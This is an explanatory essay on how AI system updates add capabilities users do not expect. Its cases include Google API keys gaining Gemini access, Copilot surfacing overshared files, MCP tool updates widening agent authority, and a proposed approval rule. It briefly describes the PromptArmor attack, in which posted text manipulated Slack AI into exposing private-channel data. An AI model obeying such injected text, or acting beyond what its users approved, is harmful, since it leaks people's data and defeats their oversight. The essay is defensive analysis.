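# When AI updates add capabilities that users do not expect

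## How can an improvement to an AI system become a hazard?

Companies keep changing AI systems after release. They retrain the model (the program, trained on large amounts of data, that turns requests into text or actions), connect it to more software, and rewrite its standing instructions. Most of these updates make the system better, and some let it do things it could not do before. By then, users have granted permissions, written instructions and decided what to check to suit the older version. If an update adds an ability and users don't adjust these arrangements, the improvement can cause damage even when every part of the system works correctly.

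Suppose a bookkeeper at a small firm tells an AI assistant to "deal with the invoices that come in each week." The firm's accounting software offers only one kind of access, so the assistant has permission to pay bills as well as read them. For a year it has only read the invoices and listed them, because it couldn't complete the payment form. Each Friday the bookkeeper strikes out duplicates and anything odd, then pays the rest. One Tuesday the provider releases a better version. On Wednesday, under the same instruction and permission, the assistant completes the payment form and pays every invoice in the inbox, including a forged one, before the bookkeeper has checked them.

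An improvement becomes a hazard when the system can do something new, someone's belief about it is out of date, and a decision or safeguard depends on that belief. The bookkeeper still thinks the assistant only makes lists. The Friday check depends on that belief because it protects the money only if no payment can happen before Friday. The bookkeeper could have withdrawn the permission in a minute if they had known about the new ability on Tuesday. Even with the mistaken belief, no money would have been lost if the bank had required a second signature on every payment. The hazard can exist for months without causing harm until a forged invoice arrives.

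An *added capability* is something a system can do, or do reliably, only after an update. A *stale expectation* is a belief about what a system can or will do that was right before an update and is wrong after it. The bookkeeper had a stale expectation rather than plain ignorance, because the belief came from watching the assistant for a year and was correct before the update.

The assistant in this story is loosely called an agent, a system that takes actions as well as producing text. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) does not settle the competing definitions of the word, but the ability to act is what matters here. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) identifies this ability as the important difference between agents and earlier generative models, because an agent directly affects the systems it connects to. It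 also lists "least privilege", the rule that an agent should have only the access its task needs, first among ten principles for managing such systems. This suggests that the original mistake was the excess permission, and correcting it is the right remedy. But the permission did no harm while the assistant could not use it, so nobody had a reason to look at it for a year, until the update made it dangerous.

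Safety engineers knew about accidents of this kind long before language models existed. Nancy Leveson, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, distinguishes accidents in which a component fails from "system accidents", which arise from how components interact. An investigator who inspected the bookkeeper's assistant, the permission and the Friday check separately would find that none of them had failed.

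AI differs in how users form their beliefs about what a system can do. Few learn this from a specification; they learn it by using the assistant. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes how, when the system changes, the user's picture of it "remains anchored to an earlier system state". The paper's subject is a related problem, *update opacity*, a term from Hatherley's earlier work. It means that a user cannot say why the new version gives a different output for the same input. The bookkeeper's problem starts earlier, with not knowing that anything has changed. The bookkeeper doesn't need a full explanation of the change, only one line saying that the assistant can now pay bills.

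### What an update can change

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts changes to a released system into three layers: model, system and surface. The bookkeeper's assistant could have gained its new ability from a change to any of these.

The model layer is the trained network, above all its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers can change the weights through further training, through distillation, which trains one model to imitate another, or through quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save computing power. Gradual improvement in the weights can produce what looks like a new ability. Suppose that paying a bill takes twenty clicks and entries, and that the old model gets each one right 75% of the time. If the errors are independent, it completes the payment about once in three hundred attempts (0.75 to the twentieth power is roughly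 0.003), and a bookkeeper who runs it weekly will most likely not see it succeed in a year. If the new model gets each step right 97% of the time, it succeeds more than half the time. The definition of an added capability therefore has to include things that a system could previously do only by luck.

The system layer is everything the provider or a developer builds around the model. It includes

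- the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's own;
- *retrieval*, which fetches documents for the model to read;
- *routing*, which decides which of several models answers a request;
- classifiers that filter what goes in or comes out;
- limits on how much computing the model may spend on an answer;
- and the model's tools.

A provider can change what an AI system can do without changing the model, by giving it a new *tool*, a piece of outside software that the model can call on. In the Model Context Protocol (2024), a standard for connecting models to tools, tools let a model query a database, run a computation or call an *API* (application programming interface, the channel through which one program sends requests to another). The protocol is designed to let the model find and use tools automatically, though with a human in the loop. For example,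 OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that on September 29, 2026, the company added computer use to its Agents API, a service for building agents, so that agents could complete tasks in a web browser. A month later, developers became able to replace an agent's whole list of tools in the middle of a session.

The surface layer is what people use to access the system, such as a phone app, a website or an API. Abraham and Bucknall include differences between a provider's chatbot and its API in this category, as well as the replacement of one model by another during a conversation. It is the loosest of their categories, since a standing difference between two products is not an update. But such a difference can mislead people in the same way. For example, a developer who sees a task fail in the chat app may wrongly assume that it will also fail through the API.

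Abraham and Bucknall point out that current governance frameworks mostly cover the model, while many changes happen in the system around it. Users can be affected in the same way by either kind of change, but changes outside the model are harder to trace afterwards because the version names that providers publish mostly describe the model.

### Names, versions and silence

Developers choose a model by putting its name in each request. Some of these names are *aliases*, which the provider can point to newer versions over time. Google replaces the model behind its "latest" aliases with every new release, after two weeks' notice by email. OpenAI moved its chat-latest alias to a newer model four times between late June and late November 2026. A program that uses an alias gets each new model without any action by its developers. If they don't update their expectations either, the gap between what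 they expect and what the model does can grow with each replacement, a process called *expectation drift*.

A *pinned snapshot* is a model name meant to refer to one fixed version. Pinning is the obvious protection against unexpected changes, but it is partial because it fixes the model layer while parts of the system layer can still change. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* not to change the weights or configuration behind an existing model name. It also warns that the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (which picks each next word from the model's candidates) can change, and that these changes occasionally produce minor differences in behavior.

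Providers also describe some updates as *backward compatible*, meaning that every request that used to work still works. OpenAI's *API Overview* lists new web addresses for requests, new optional settings and new event types as such changes, and warns separately that a model's behavior can differ from one snapshot to the next. Users cannot tell from the label what new things the system can do.

Sometimes people outside the company would not know of a change, and Abraham and Bucknall call such a change a *silent update*. They define the term in two ways. In the body of the paper, it is a change that "materially affects user-facing behavior without corresponding public disclosure". In the table of terms they use for scoring, it is a change without disclosure that ties it to "a specific named version and effective date". A blog post saying that the assistant is now smarter might count as disclosure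 under the first definition but would not under the second. The first definition also depends on the word "materially", and Abraham and Bucknall themselves criticize regulators for leaving "material" change undefined. Combining the two gives a more workable definition, in which a silent update is a change that affects users' experience of a system without public disclosure tied to a named version and date.

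Unannounced updates are more likely to leave users with outdated expectations, but announced ones can too. In June 2025 Google emailed Android users to say that from July 7 its assistant, Gemini, would be able to help with the Phone, Messages and WhatsApp apps whether a setting called Gemini Apps Activity was on or off, according to Android Authority's *You're not alone* (2025). Some users who had opted out could not tell from the email whether Gemini would access those apps anyway. Google then explained that people could now use Gemini for everyday tasks such as calls and messages with the activity setting off, and Android Authority concluded that the change was good for users. That seems fair, but anyone who had turned the setting off and assumed this stopped Gemini from sending messages was wrong from July 7, even though their setting had not changed. Users control Gemini's access to the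 Messages app in a separate menu, where it is connected by default and can be disconnected, according to Google's *Send messages with the Gemini mobile app on Android*.

### Added, lost or only different

An added capability can go unnoticed until the system uses it, because people who rely on the system not having it have no failed task to alert them. Most complaints about AI updates concern other changes, such as a *lost capability*, where the system can no longer do something reliably or at all, or a *change of style*, where the assistant becomes curt or chatty, or speaks with a different accent. These changes can also cause real trouble, but users tend to notice them quickly, because work fails or the new tone is irritating from the first sentence.

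A single release can include more than one kind of change. When OpenAI released a new voice model on November 19, 2026, it listed better pronunciation and steadier accents, which are mostly changes in style, along with better transcription, which is a change in ability. The same change can also count as a different kind depending on when a person formed their beliefs about the system. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug that had degraded image understanding in two models released three days earlier. For the company, the fix restored a capability, but for a developer who had tested the models on September 23 and decided that an agent that misread every screen needed no limit on what it could click, it added one without a change in the model's name. OpenAI advised customers whose work involved images to rerun their evaluations.

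### Whose expectations go stale

End users are the most obvious group, and they have little information about what a system can do. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), people trying AI agents for the first time worked out what the agents could do from the results they got, since the systems gave few clear cues in advance. Beliefs formed this way are based on past versions of a system. *What Lies Beneath?* (2023), a study of facial recognition, found that users did not recognize an unannounced model update, and that even people with long experience of the old model formed inconsistent theories about the new one. Its findings also suggest that an unannounced gain in accuracy may require users to change how they work.

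*Developers*, who build products on somebody else's model, at least have changelogs and tests. But they build their assumptions about what the model can do into their code. They may write a prompt to work around a weakness, or leave out a confirmation step because the model never got far enough to need one. These choices still affect how the product behaves after the developer has forgotten the assumptions behind them.

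Administrators decide what an organization's software may reach. Microsoft's *Governance in the age of AI*, a guide based on the company's own use of its Copilot assistant, warns that "security through obscurity doesn't cut it" once an assistant can search all of an organization's data in an instant. Microsoft tells administrators of SharePoint, its document service, that Copilot shows employees only what they already had permission to view. But Copilot makes that material easier to find. Before Copilot, a salary file that everyone could open but nobody could find was safe enough in practice, so an administrator who left it there had judged the situation correctly at the time.

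The last group is *people who never use the system but whose data it can read*. The colleague whose salary is in that file may never have opened Copilot. Similarly, people who post online under a pseudonym have relied on the effort it would take to identify them. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) shows that language models have greatly reduced that effort. These people are on no provider's mailing list and have no settings to review. The beliefs of all four groups were sound when they formed them. Developers who published Google API keys in their web pages were also right to treat them as harmless identifiers, until the same keys began to give access to Gemini.

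## What happens when old permissions and shared data gain new uses?

An API key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request. For more than a decade, Google told developers that its keys for services such as Maps were not secrets, because their main purpose was to show which customer to bill. Google instructed Maps developers to paste the key into the code of a web page, where any visitor can read it. It gave the same assurance in its security checklist for Firebase, a platform for building apps. A stranger who copied a key might make requests at the owner's expense, but the key alone did not give access to anything private.

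Then Google launched the Gemini API, which lets programs send requests to its language models, and allowed it to accept keys of the same kind. Joe Leon, in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* (2026), described how a harmless key became a dangerous one in three steps:

1. A developer creates a key for Maps and puts it in a public web page, as Google instructs.
2. Perhaps years later, somebody switches on the Gemini API in the same *project*, the unit in which Google groups a customer's services, keys and bills.
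3. The old key can now call Gemini, and Google does not warn the developer.

The third step depended on Google creating new keys unrestricted by default. Unless a developer limited a key to particular services, it worked for every service in the project, including any that someone switched on later. Anyone who copied such a key from a web page could then read files the owner had uploaded to Gemini, use up the owner's quota, or run up charges that Leon estimated at thousands of dollars a day.

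The new ability came from an AI service added to an old platform, not from a new or retrained model, and it belonged to the key. Like the bookkeeper's belief, the developer's became outdated. It was right when they published the key and became wrong on the day a colleague switched on Gemini for an experiment. The result was *widened authority*, in which a change lets an agent, tool or credential do more than its owner approved. Leon similarly calls the flaw a privilege escalation rather than a misconfiguration. The keys were configured correctly at the start and became dangerous later, while their settings stayed the same.

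Leon's employer, Truffle Security, makes software that finds leaked credentials. To see how common the problem was, its researchers searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, an archive of about 700 terabytes of public web pages, and found 2,863 live keys that could call Gemini. The keys' owners included major financial institutions, security companies, recruiting firms and Google. One of Google's keys had been in the code of a public product page since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. When the researchers used it to send a request, the API returned a list of available models.

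Somebody could have abused the 2,863 keys, but Leon does not estimate how many people did. The search also left out mobile apps. According to PPC Land's *Google API keys hiding in plain sight now unlock Gemini AI*, the security firm Quokka scanned 250,000 apps in February 2026 and found Google keys written into 39.5% of them, with more than 35,000 different keys. Quokka counted keys whether or not they could reach Gemini, so its total can't simply be added to Leon's.

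### From "intended" behavior to a bug

Truffle Security reported the flaw on November 21, 2025. Four days later, Google replied that the behavior was intended. That was true in a narrow sense, because an unrestricted key is supposed to work for every service in its project, and this one did. This resembles the system accidents Leveson describes, in which each part behaves as its designers intended.

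On December 1 the researchers sent Google examples from its own websites. The next day Google changed the report's category from "Customer Issue" to "Bug" and raised its severity. By December 12 it had a plan to find exposed keys and block them from Gemini, and in January it classified the flaw as a privilege escalation. Leon credits the examples with changing Google's mind. They made it hard to keep treating the problem as a customer's mistake, because Google's own teams had made the same mistake.

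Google took until summer to fix the underlying problem. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) reports that from May 7, 2026, Google blocked long-dormant unrestricted keys and required at least one restriction on each new key created in its Cloud Console. The main change came on June 19, when Google stopped accepting any unrestricted key for Gemini. New keys from AI Studio, Google's website for building with Gemini, are now *authorization keys*, which carry the identity of a specific account and by default work only for Gemini.

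Google also planned to reject all keys of the older, standard type in September 2026, but it is unclear whether it did. In early September, Google still described this step as coming, and standard keys with restrictions still worked. Abbi Labs' *Is the Google API key (AIza...) in your frontend safe?* (2026), a security vendor's guide last updated on November 29, covers the rejection of unrestricted keys but does not mention the rejection of all standard keys. Google may have postponed that step, though an omission from a vendor's guide is weak evidence.

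The answer matters less for owners of old Maps keys, because the June change had already stopped those keys from gaining access to Gemini without their owners' knowledge. A standard key now needs restrictions before it can call Gemini, and Google's instructions tell the owner to set them by choosing which services the key may reach. The September plan also concerned which keys the Gemini API would accept, according to the timeline in *The Gemini API key abuse fix is here*, a guide from the cloud consultancy DoiT.

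When people's expectations are out of date, a company can tell them so or change the system to make those expectations correct again. Google gave some notice by email and in its documentation, and in June it changed the system so that old unrestricted Maps keys can no longer call Gemini. This protects even key owners whom no notice would reach. Developers who had been calling Gemini with unrestricted keys on purpose lost that ability, but they could at least see from their failed requests that something had changed.

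### What the owners lost

Several owners have described their losses on Google's developer forum. In *Unexpected $67k+ Gemini API spike in 19 hours* (2026), a South Korean startup reports charges of about $67,000 in April 2026 on a project that had never used Gemini in its product. (The post's start and end times are about 30 hours apart, so the "19 hours" in the title may be a mistake.) At the peak, strangers were sending 931 requests a second with a key that Google had created automatically in 2016 for the startup's Android app. Google's support staff told the startup that the project might have been compromised, but declined to adjust the bill. The appeal was still pending on May 23.

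The startup says its key should have been safe. According to Firebase's documentation, Google would restrict existing keys of this kind to Firebase services starting in May 2024. The startup says the restriction was never applied to its key, and that the restriction field was still blank in April 2026. If so, a customer who relied on the documentation would have been worse off than one who had never read it and checked the key by hand. Leon's sequence requires someone to switch on the Gemini API, but the startup's post doesn't explain who did so or when.

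The second account, *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* (2026), is more complete. A man who runs the website of his family's tire shop in Brazil describes charges of about $14,000 on June 10, 2026, nine days before Google's repair. The shop's usual bill was $44 a month. He had created the key in 2021 to show a map on its public website. On December 27, 2025, he used AI Studio to build a small internal app for classifying tires, and approved its request to enable Gemini. He reports that Google's monitoring data shows 593,546 of roughly 594,000 Gemini calls came from the 2021 key.

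This account includes every step of Leon's sequence, with dates. The owner switched on Gemini 15 days after Google had shared its repair plan with Truffle Security, and he says AI Studio still gave no warning that older keys would gain access.

The shop's other protections had also suited a business that spent $44 a month. The owner says that Google charged the card four times in 31 minutes, in rising amounts, until the card reached its limit. An automated alert came two hours after the attack, and the billing data took ten hours to appear. Checking the bill occasionally is reasonable for a map widget, whose costs grow slowly, but it is little use when someone can use a key to run up thousands of dollars in charges in an hour.

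Both accounts come from customers who were asking for refunds, and Google has not published its own account of either case. Other people in the same discussions report bills of £2,700 and $13,000 under similar circumstances. Truffle Security also cites a small business in Canada with a $10,000 bill and a developer with a $1 million bill. These reports show that more than two customers were affected, but they don't give a reliable total for the losses.

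The best-known bill has not been shown to result from the flaw. heise online's *Google's unprotected API keys a security and cost risk* describes a three-person startup in Mexico that normally paid $180 a month and received a bill for $82,314.44 in February 2026. heise online presents it as an example of the flaw, and Truffle Security lists it among the consequences while calling the key stolen. Neither shows that the key was an old public one that had gained new powers. A thief could run up the same bill with a key that was always meant for Gemini and that its owner always knew to be secret, and such a key would have gained no unexpected powers. Another founder, replying to the tire shop's post, described a bill of about $80,000 on a key for AI Studio, which sounds like ordinary theft of this kind.

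### Files that anyone could open and nobody could find

In an office, the old permission is usually a sharing setting, like the one that let every employee open the salary file. That setting did nothing to protect the file, which was fairly safe because it was hard to find.

Lawyers call this protection *practical obscurity*, a phrase the US Supreme Court used in 1989. The court held that the FBI could refuse to release its summary of a person's criminal record, even though many of the entries were public in courthouses around the country. It distinguished between scattered records that a diligent searcher could collect and a single compiled file.

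Microsoft 365 Copilot removes much of the effort of searching. An employee can ask what managers in the company earn, and Copilot can look through everything that the employee is allowed to open. Even an employee who isn't looking for pay data could be shown the salary file after asking about next year's budget, because the file is relevant. This makes accidental disclosure more likely than with ordinary search, where people mostly find what they were looking for.

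Microsoft responded to this problem in 2024 by introducing Restricted SharePoint Search, a setting that limits company-wide search and Copilot to at most 100 sites that administrators choose. The setting doesn't change permissions, but it makes some overshared files harder to find again while administrators review who has access. It also makes both products less useful, which is why Microsoft presents it as temporary. It is hard to say how much harm overshared files have caused through Copilot, because much of the public evidence comes from companies that sell tools for finding such files, and an employee who learns a colleague's salary this way has little reason to report it.

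Slack AI, the assistant in a widely used workplace chat service, had a similar problem, which an update then made larger. Any member of a Slack workspace can search its public channels, including ones they have never joined. Most people don't read channels they haven't joined, so a message in a tiny public channel was close to private in practice. The assistant, however, can use such a message in its answers. In August 2024, the security firm PromptArmor showed that a person could exploit this by posting text that manipulated the assistant into exposing information from somebody else's private channel. Slack at first replied that the assistant was intended to use messages from public channels, much as Google did a year later. It then released a patch and said it had no evidence of unauthorized access to customer data.

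PromptArmor also pointed out that Slack had extended the assistant from messages to files on August 14, days before PromptArmor published its findings. A member who had learned in July that Slack AI answered only from messages would have been wrong by mid-August, even though nobody had changed any file's sharing settings. This case resembles the bookkeeper's more than the Copilot case does, because Slack added the capability to an existing assistant, while Copilot arrived in an office that had none.

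### Old photos and posts

People often have no permission left to review for things they have already published. Someone who posted a holiday photo in 2019 might have taken the sensible precaution of removing the location data their phone had stored in the file. A skilled investigator could sometimes still work out the place from the buildings or plants, but few people would spend an afternoon doing that for a stranger's photo.

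In April 2025, OpenAI released o3, a model that could examine images as part of its reasoning, and within a day users were sharing examples of it naming the places where photos had been taken. TechCrunch, a technology news site, compared it with the older GPT-4o on a number of photos. GPT-4o gave the same correct answer more often than not, and faster, though o3 recognized a bar in New York that GPT-4o had placed in Britain. This suggests that users were partly noticing an ability that already existed. OpenAI replied that it had trained its models to refuse requests for private information and that it monitored for abuse. Even if o3 was only a modest improvement, the precaution taken by the person in the photo has lost much of its value since 2019, and no single release made that clear to them.

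Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich measured the effect more carefully for written posts in *Beyond Memorization* (2023). They gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for personal details such as location, age and income. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 got 51% of the details right, the largest version 66%, and GPT-4 about 85%. Every model received the same comments, so the differences come from the models. People had worked out the correct answers for the test, so the models found nothing that people could not, but the researchers estimated that the models did the work at about a hundredth of the cost of human labor.

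In their deanonymization study, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues used language models to uncover whole identities rather than just personal details. In the best result, the models correctly matched 68% of the pseudonymous profiles, and 90% of the matches they proposed were right. At that level of accuracy, the best earlier method matched almost nobody. To score the results, the researchers needed people whose accounts they could already link. Some of these people had publicly linked their own accounts, and the researchers removed those links from the data. People who work hard to keep two identities separate may well be harder to match, but most people who post under a pseudonym don't work that hard, and until recently they had little reason to.

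These cases are harder to repair than the others. Google could cut off old keys in June, and an administrator can close a folder in a minute. But a person who deletes an old post can't delete the copies other people have, including those in web archives like the one where Truffle Security found the keys. Providers can train their models to refuse such requests, but someone else may be running a model that doesn't refuse them.

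### Were the old permissions careless anyway?

In all these cases, the permission or the data stayed the same, but someone could do more with it. A skeptic might answer that this only exposed existing mistakes, and that AI is wrongly blamed for them. On this view, the key should have had restrictions, the salary file should have been in a private folder, and people should know that whatever they post is public.

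This reply is persuasive for the keys. Restricting a key to Maps takes a few minutes and would have blocked the Gemini charges. The tire shop's website manager objects, in *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, that he can't have failed to restrict a key against a service that did not exist in 2021. That is a fair point about blame, but he could still have taken the precaution, because a restriction lists the services a key may use and blocks all others, including ones that don't exist yet. The practical case for least privilege is that the owner does not have to predict what will become dangerous.

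Still, Google made this choice the default and its own teams made it too, so "careless" is an odd word for it. In the South Korean case, Google had created the key itself. Some precautions would not have helped, either. When another forum member asked the tire shop's website manager whether he had limited the number of requests his site would accept, he replied that a limit would have been useless because the attackers took the key and called Gemini without going through his site.

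The charge of carelessness is weaker for the office files. The permissions were too broad, but an organization may have years of shared folders, and reviewing them all takes a lot of work. When hardly anyone could find the files, it was reasonable to put other security work first. Fixing the permissions became more urgent once the assistant made the files easier to find. The charge mostly fails for the photos and posts. People chose to publish them, but often the only stricter option was not to post at all, and it seems harsh to call someone careless for not foreseeing in 2019 what a model could infer in 2026.

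Even where the charge is fair, it does not help an owner decide when to act. Most people and organizations have more old permissions than they can review, and they need to know when one has become urgent. The provider is in the best position to know, because it decides when a new service will accept old keys or when an assistant will start to read files. It could warn owners at that moment, which would help if they read the warning, or it could leave old permissions out of the new service until their owners opt in. By the tire shop's account, on December 27, 2025, AI Studio already restricted the new keys it created to Gemini, but it still let the 2021 Maps key call Gemini.

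## Can an update that breaks nothing still give an agent more power?

The old Maps keys became dangerous when Google added a new service that accepted them. An agent's tools can also gain power when their developers release routine updates. Developers have good reason to check that an update breaks nothing, but an update that passes this check can still let the agent do more than the user approved, and much of today's software does not check for that.

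In the Model Context Protocol, a *server* is a program that offers tools, and a *client* is the part of an AI application that connects to servers and passes on the agent's calls. For each tool, the server publishes a name, a plain-language description and an *input schema*, a machine-readable list of the *arguments* the tool accepts. Arguments are details the agent fills in for each call, such as which file to read. Applications commonly ask the user before the agent first uses a tool, and the user can allow that one call or allow the tool from then on.

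*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) points out that a standing approval of this kind attaches to the tool's name. It covers every later call to that tool, whatever the arguments. A user who approves a search tool while the agent is looking for prices in a sales folder has also approved searches of the whole home directory. The approval is often too broad from the start, and an update can broaden it further.

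Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a server's tools may change over time, and the server should notify clients that have signed up for such notices. The notice contains no details, so a client must fetch the new list and compare it with the old one to learn what changed, but the specification doesn't require it to do so. The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but its security advice for clients doesn't include asking for approval again when an approved tool changes.

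Tools change often. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced 515 servers through 9,273 versions. Of the tools the servers started with, 32.5% had changed by the latest version and another 22.1% were gone. The average number of arguments also rose from release to release.

### One new argument

*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) shows how an update can be fully backward compatible and still widen an agent's authority. Its example is Desktop Commander, a server that lets an agent run commands on a computer. In version 0.1.34, the server's `execute_command` tool accepted two arguments, the command to run and a time limit, and rejected any others. Version 0.1.35 added an optional `shell` argument, which accepts any text.

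A shell is a program that interprets typed commands. Bash and PowerShell are two examples, and they differ in grammar and in the names of many commands. The computer's owner might write a rule for Bash that lets the agent list and read files but not delete them. The rule checks the text of each command. From version 0.1.35, the agent can also choose which shell interprets that text. The rule still runs on every call, but it may not recognize, and so may not block, another shell's commands for deleting files.

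This update makes little difference to an owner with no such rule, because an agent that may run any command can usually start a different shell anyway. It affects owners who had written a rule. Under 0.1.34, they were right to believe that the rule covered everything the tool could run, but that belief became outdated when they installed the new release, even though the update broke nothing.

Developers who maintain a tool need to know whether old calls still work. People who have approved the tool need to know whether the agent can now do more. The answers are independent, so all four combinations can occur:

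| | The agent gains no authority | The agent gains authority |
|---|---|---|
| **Old calls still work** | Only the tool's description changes | The tool gains an optional choice of shell |
| **Some old calls fail** | An optional argument becomes compulsory | The tool gains a new compulsory argument |

The top right cell is the dangerous one for users, because no failed call alerts them to the change.

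### When an approval should survive an update

Ameur and colleagues turn this distinction into a precise test. Write S for the old input schema and S′ for the new one, and let [S] be the set of all calls that S accepts. The update is backward compatible when

[S] ⊆ [S′]

which means that the new schema accepts every call the old one did. Now let K be the arguments that carry authority, and let π_K[S] be the set of all combinations of values that those arguments can have in calls that S accepts. The update is *non-amplifying* when

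π_K[S′] ⊆ π_K[S]

which means that every combination the new schema allows was already possible under the old one. The two inclusions run in opposite directions. Backward compatibility requires that the update take nothing away, and non-amplification requires that it add nothing that matters.

In the Desktop Commander example, the old schema did not let the agent supply `shell`, so the server determined its value. The new schema lets the agent omit `shell` or set it to any text. The new set of possibilities is larger than the old one, so the update fails the test.

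The condition refers to combinations because arguments can depend on one another. For example, a tool might require either a document's ID or its file path, and an update might remove that requirement. A call could already omit either argument, so checking them one at a time would reveal nothing new. But a call can now omit both, which lets the server choose the document.

An argument carries authority if its value can change what the tool acts on, where it sends data, on whose behalf it acts or how it runs. Examples include the choice of shell and the web address that will receive the results, but not a limit on the number of search results. Software can't reliably identify these arguments by name. When the researchers tried a labeling program that relied on names, a quarter of the arguments it flagged carried no authority, and it missed at least 40% of those that did. They therefore treat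 every argument as carrying authority by default, unless the client's own list marks it as harmless.

When a server publishes a changed tool, the client applies the following rule:

1. Suspend the tool if the server's identity has changed.
2. Suspend it if the client's list now marks as harmless an argument that used to count as carrying authority.
3. Suspend it if the server no longer describes the tool as read-only, or now describes it as destructive or as reaching outside systems.
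4. Keep the approval if the input schema is identical and only the title or description has changed.
5. Suspend the tool if its old schema ties arguments together in a way that rules out checking them one by one, or if the schema refers to something the client can't find.
6. Check each argument that is not on the harmless list. Suspend the tool if an argument is new to a tool that used to reject unlisted ones, has become optional, has a different default, can now be null (explicitly empty), or has disappeared although the tool used to require it or fill it in. Also suspend the tool if it has begun to accept unlisted arguments, or if the client can't confirm that every value now allowed was allowed before.
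7. Otherwise, keep the approval and add a signed entry to a log.

While a tool is suspended, the client hides it from the model and refuses calls to it. The user can approve the new version, set tighter limits on it or reject it. If an update only restricts a tool, the client applies it without asking the user, even when it breaks old calls.

Ameur and colleagues used the proof-checking program Coq to prove that, under this condition, small changes can't add up over many releases as they can in other kinds of expectation drift. The agent ends up with no new authority over the listed arguments, however many updates pass without a question. The proof assumes that each check gives the right answer, which is harder to guarantee than it looks. In a synthetic benchmark, an earlier version of the rule let through 27 of 330 changes that widened authority. In 24 of them, a required or prefilled argument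 had disappeared, which looks like a restriction but lets the server choose the value. The corrected rule let none through.

### How often it happens, and what checking costs

To find out whether such updates occur in practice, the researchers compared successive releases of 39 public servers, 604 releases in all, published between January 2025 and September 2026. They found 1,197 cases in which a tool's input schema changed. In 580 of these, every old call still worked. Of those 580, 412 (71%) widened some part of the schema, and at least 76 (13%) added or widened an argument that carries authority. For example, a tool from the web-scraping service Firecrawl gained an address it could send data to, and a tool for the code-hosting service GitLab gained a choice of target project.

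The figure of 76 depends on judgment. Two authors labeled the arguments separately. They disagreed on 29 of 176 cases, which the third author settled. Their agreement was good, but all three had a stake in the result.

The sample can't show how common the problem is. It covers official reference servers and some of the most downloaded third-party ones, all running on the user's own machine, and leaves out servers reached over the web. The name-based labeling program flagged 84 compatible changes, 66 of them correctly, and all 84 came from six third-party servers. Two of those servers account for 62. One, for automating mobile phones, added two file-path arguments to 37 tools. How often users meet the problem may therefore depend heavily on which servers they use.

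The study is more informative about the burden of different rules, because it applied them all to the same changes. One alternative is *pinning*, in which the client keeps a fingerprint of what the user approved and asks for approval again whenever the current version doesn't match it. The client can pin only the input schema or the whole definition, including the description.

| When the client asks again | Questions about existing tools | Compatible widenings it lets through |
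|---|---|---|
| Old calls might fail | 617 | 412 |
| The agent might gain authority (Ameur and colleagues) | 645 | 0 |
| The input schema differs at all | 1,197 | 0 |
| Anything in the definition differs | 2,004 | 0 |

Every rule would also require a question about each of the 907 tools that servers added during the period.

A client that uses compatibility to decide when to ask the user asks only 28 fewer questions than one that follows the new rule, but many of them are the wrong questions. It alerts the user to calls that might fail, which the user would probably have discovered anyway, and misses all 412 compatible widenings, which the new rule covers.

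Pinning the whole definition is simpler than the new rule and catches more changes. It raises 2,004 questions, of which 807 concern only a title or description. Some of those 807 may be worth asking, because the model reads the description to decide when and how to use a tool. A careless rewrite could lead the model to use the tool in new situations, and the new rule would allow that rewrite without a question.

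### What current software does

Ameur and colleagues also surveyed eight products as of September 30, 2026: three software kits for building clients, four applications and one security scanner. They ran four of the eight, read the source code of one and relied on documentation for the other three. For the tests, they built a server that changed its file-reading tool mid-session. The tool kept its name and description but lost a restriction on which files it could read and gained an address it could send data to.

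They found no product that asks for approval again because a tool's schema has widened. For Claude Desktop and the code editor Cursor, the documentation did not settle the matter. The other six did not ask:

- The official TypeScript and Python kits passed on calls that only the new schema allowed.
- Vercel's AI SDK did the same by default, though developers can turn on a check that reports any change.
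- The code editor VS Code identifies a tool by a label derived from its name, so an approval survives the update.
- Claude Code's permission rules also match tool names, according to its documentation.
- The scanner, mcp-scan, had compared only descriptions, so it gave no warning.

This is partly a gap in the protocol. A proposal, SEP-1766, would require every server to publish a fingerprint of each tool, which would make changes easier to detect. It was still open on May 1, 2026, according to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), and the July list of changes to the Model Context Protocol (2026) does not mention it.

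ChatGPT, which the survey did not cover, has a stricter system for business customers. OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* describes a "frozen" snapshot of each approved server's tools and their inputs. If the server's developer adds a choice of shell, ChatGPT does not apply the change until an administrator reviews and publishes it. On enterprise and education plans, new actions are off by default and administrators can see the changes to existing ones.

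When the live server changes, the frozen snapshot may no longer match it. Calls can then fail, and ChatGPT does not prompt the user or alert an administrator that an update needs review. One developer complained on OpenAI's forum, in Shay-NoodleSeed's *MCP App updates / notification*, that users see an app stop working and assume it is broken. The snapshot keeps an agent from gaining authority unnoticed, but it occasionally stops an app from working. This seems a good trade, since the failure is at least visible, though a message to the administrator would remove much of the confusion.

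OpenAI itself decides whether changes to plugins in its public directory go live. Its *Upload and submit your plugin* describes daily scans of each server. Changes that pass automated checks go live without a separate review. If the checks flag a change, the tool keeps its previously approved definition. Users don't have to answer a question they might not understand, but their protection depends on what OpenAI's checks look for.

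### Every new version, or only new permissions

An earlier proposal, *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025), requires approval far more often. It extends the protocol with an Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, mainly to stop dishonest providers from altering a tool after users have approved it. The provider cryptographically signs each tool definition and must issue a new signed version for any change. The client verifies the signature and asks the user to approve the new version.

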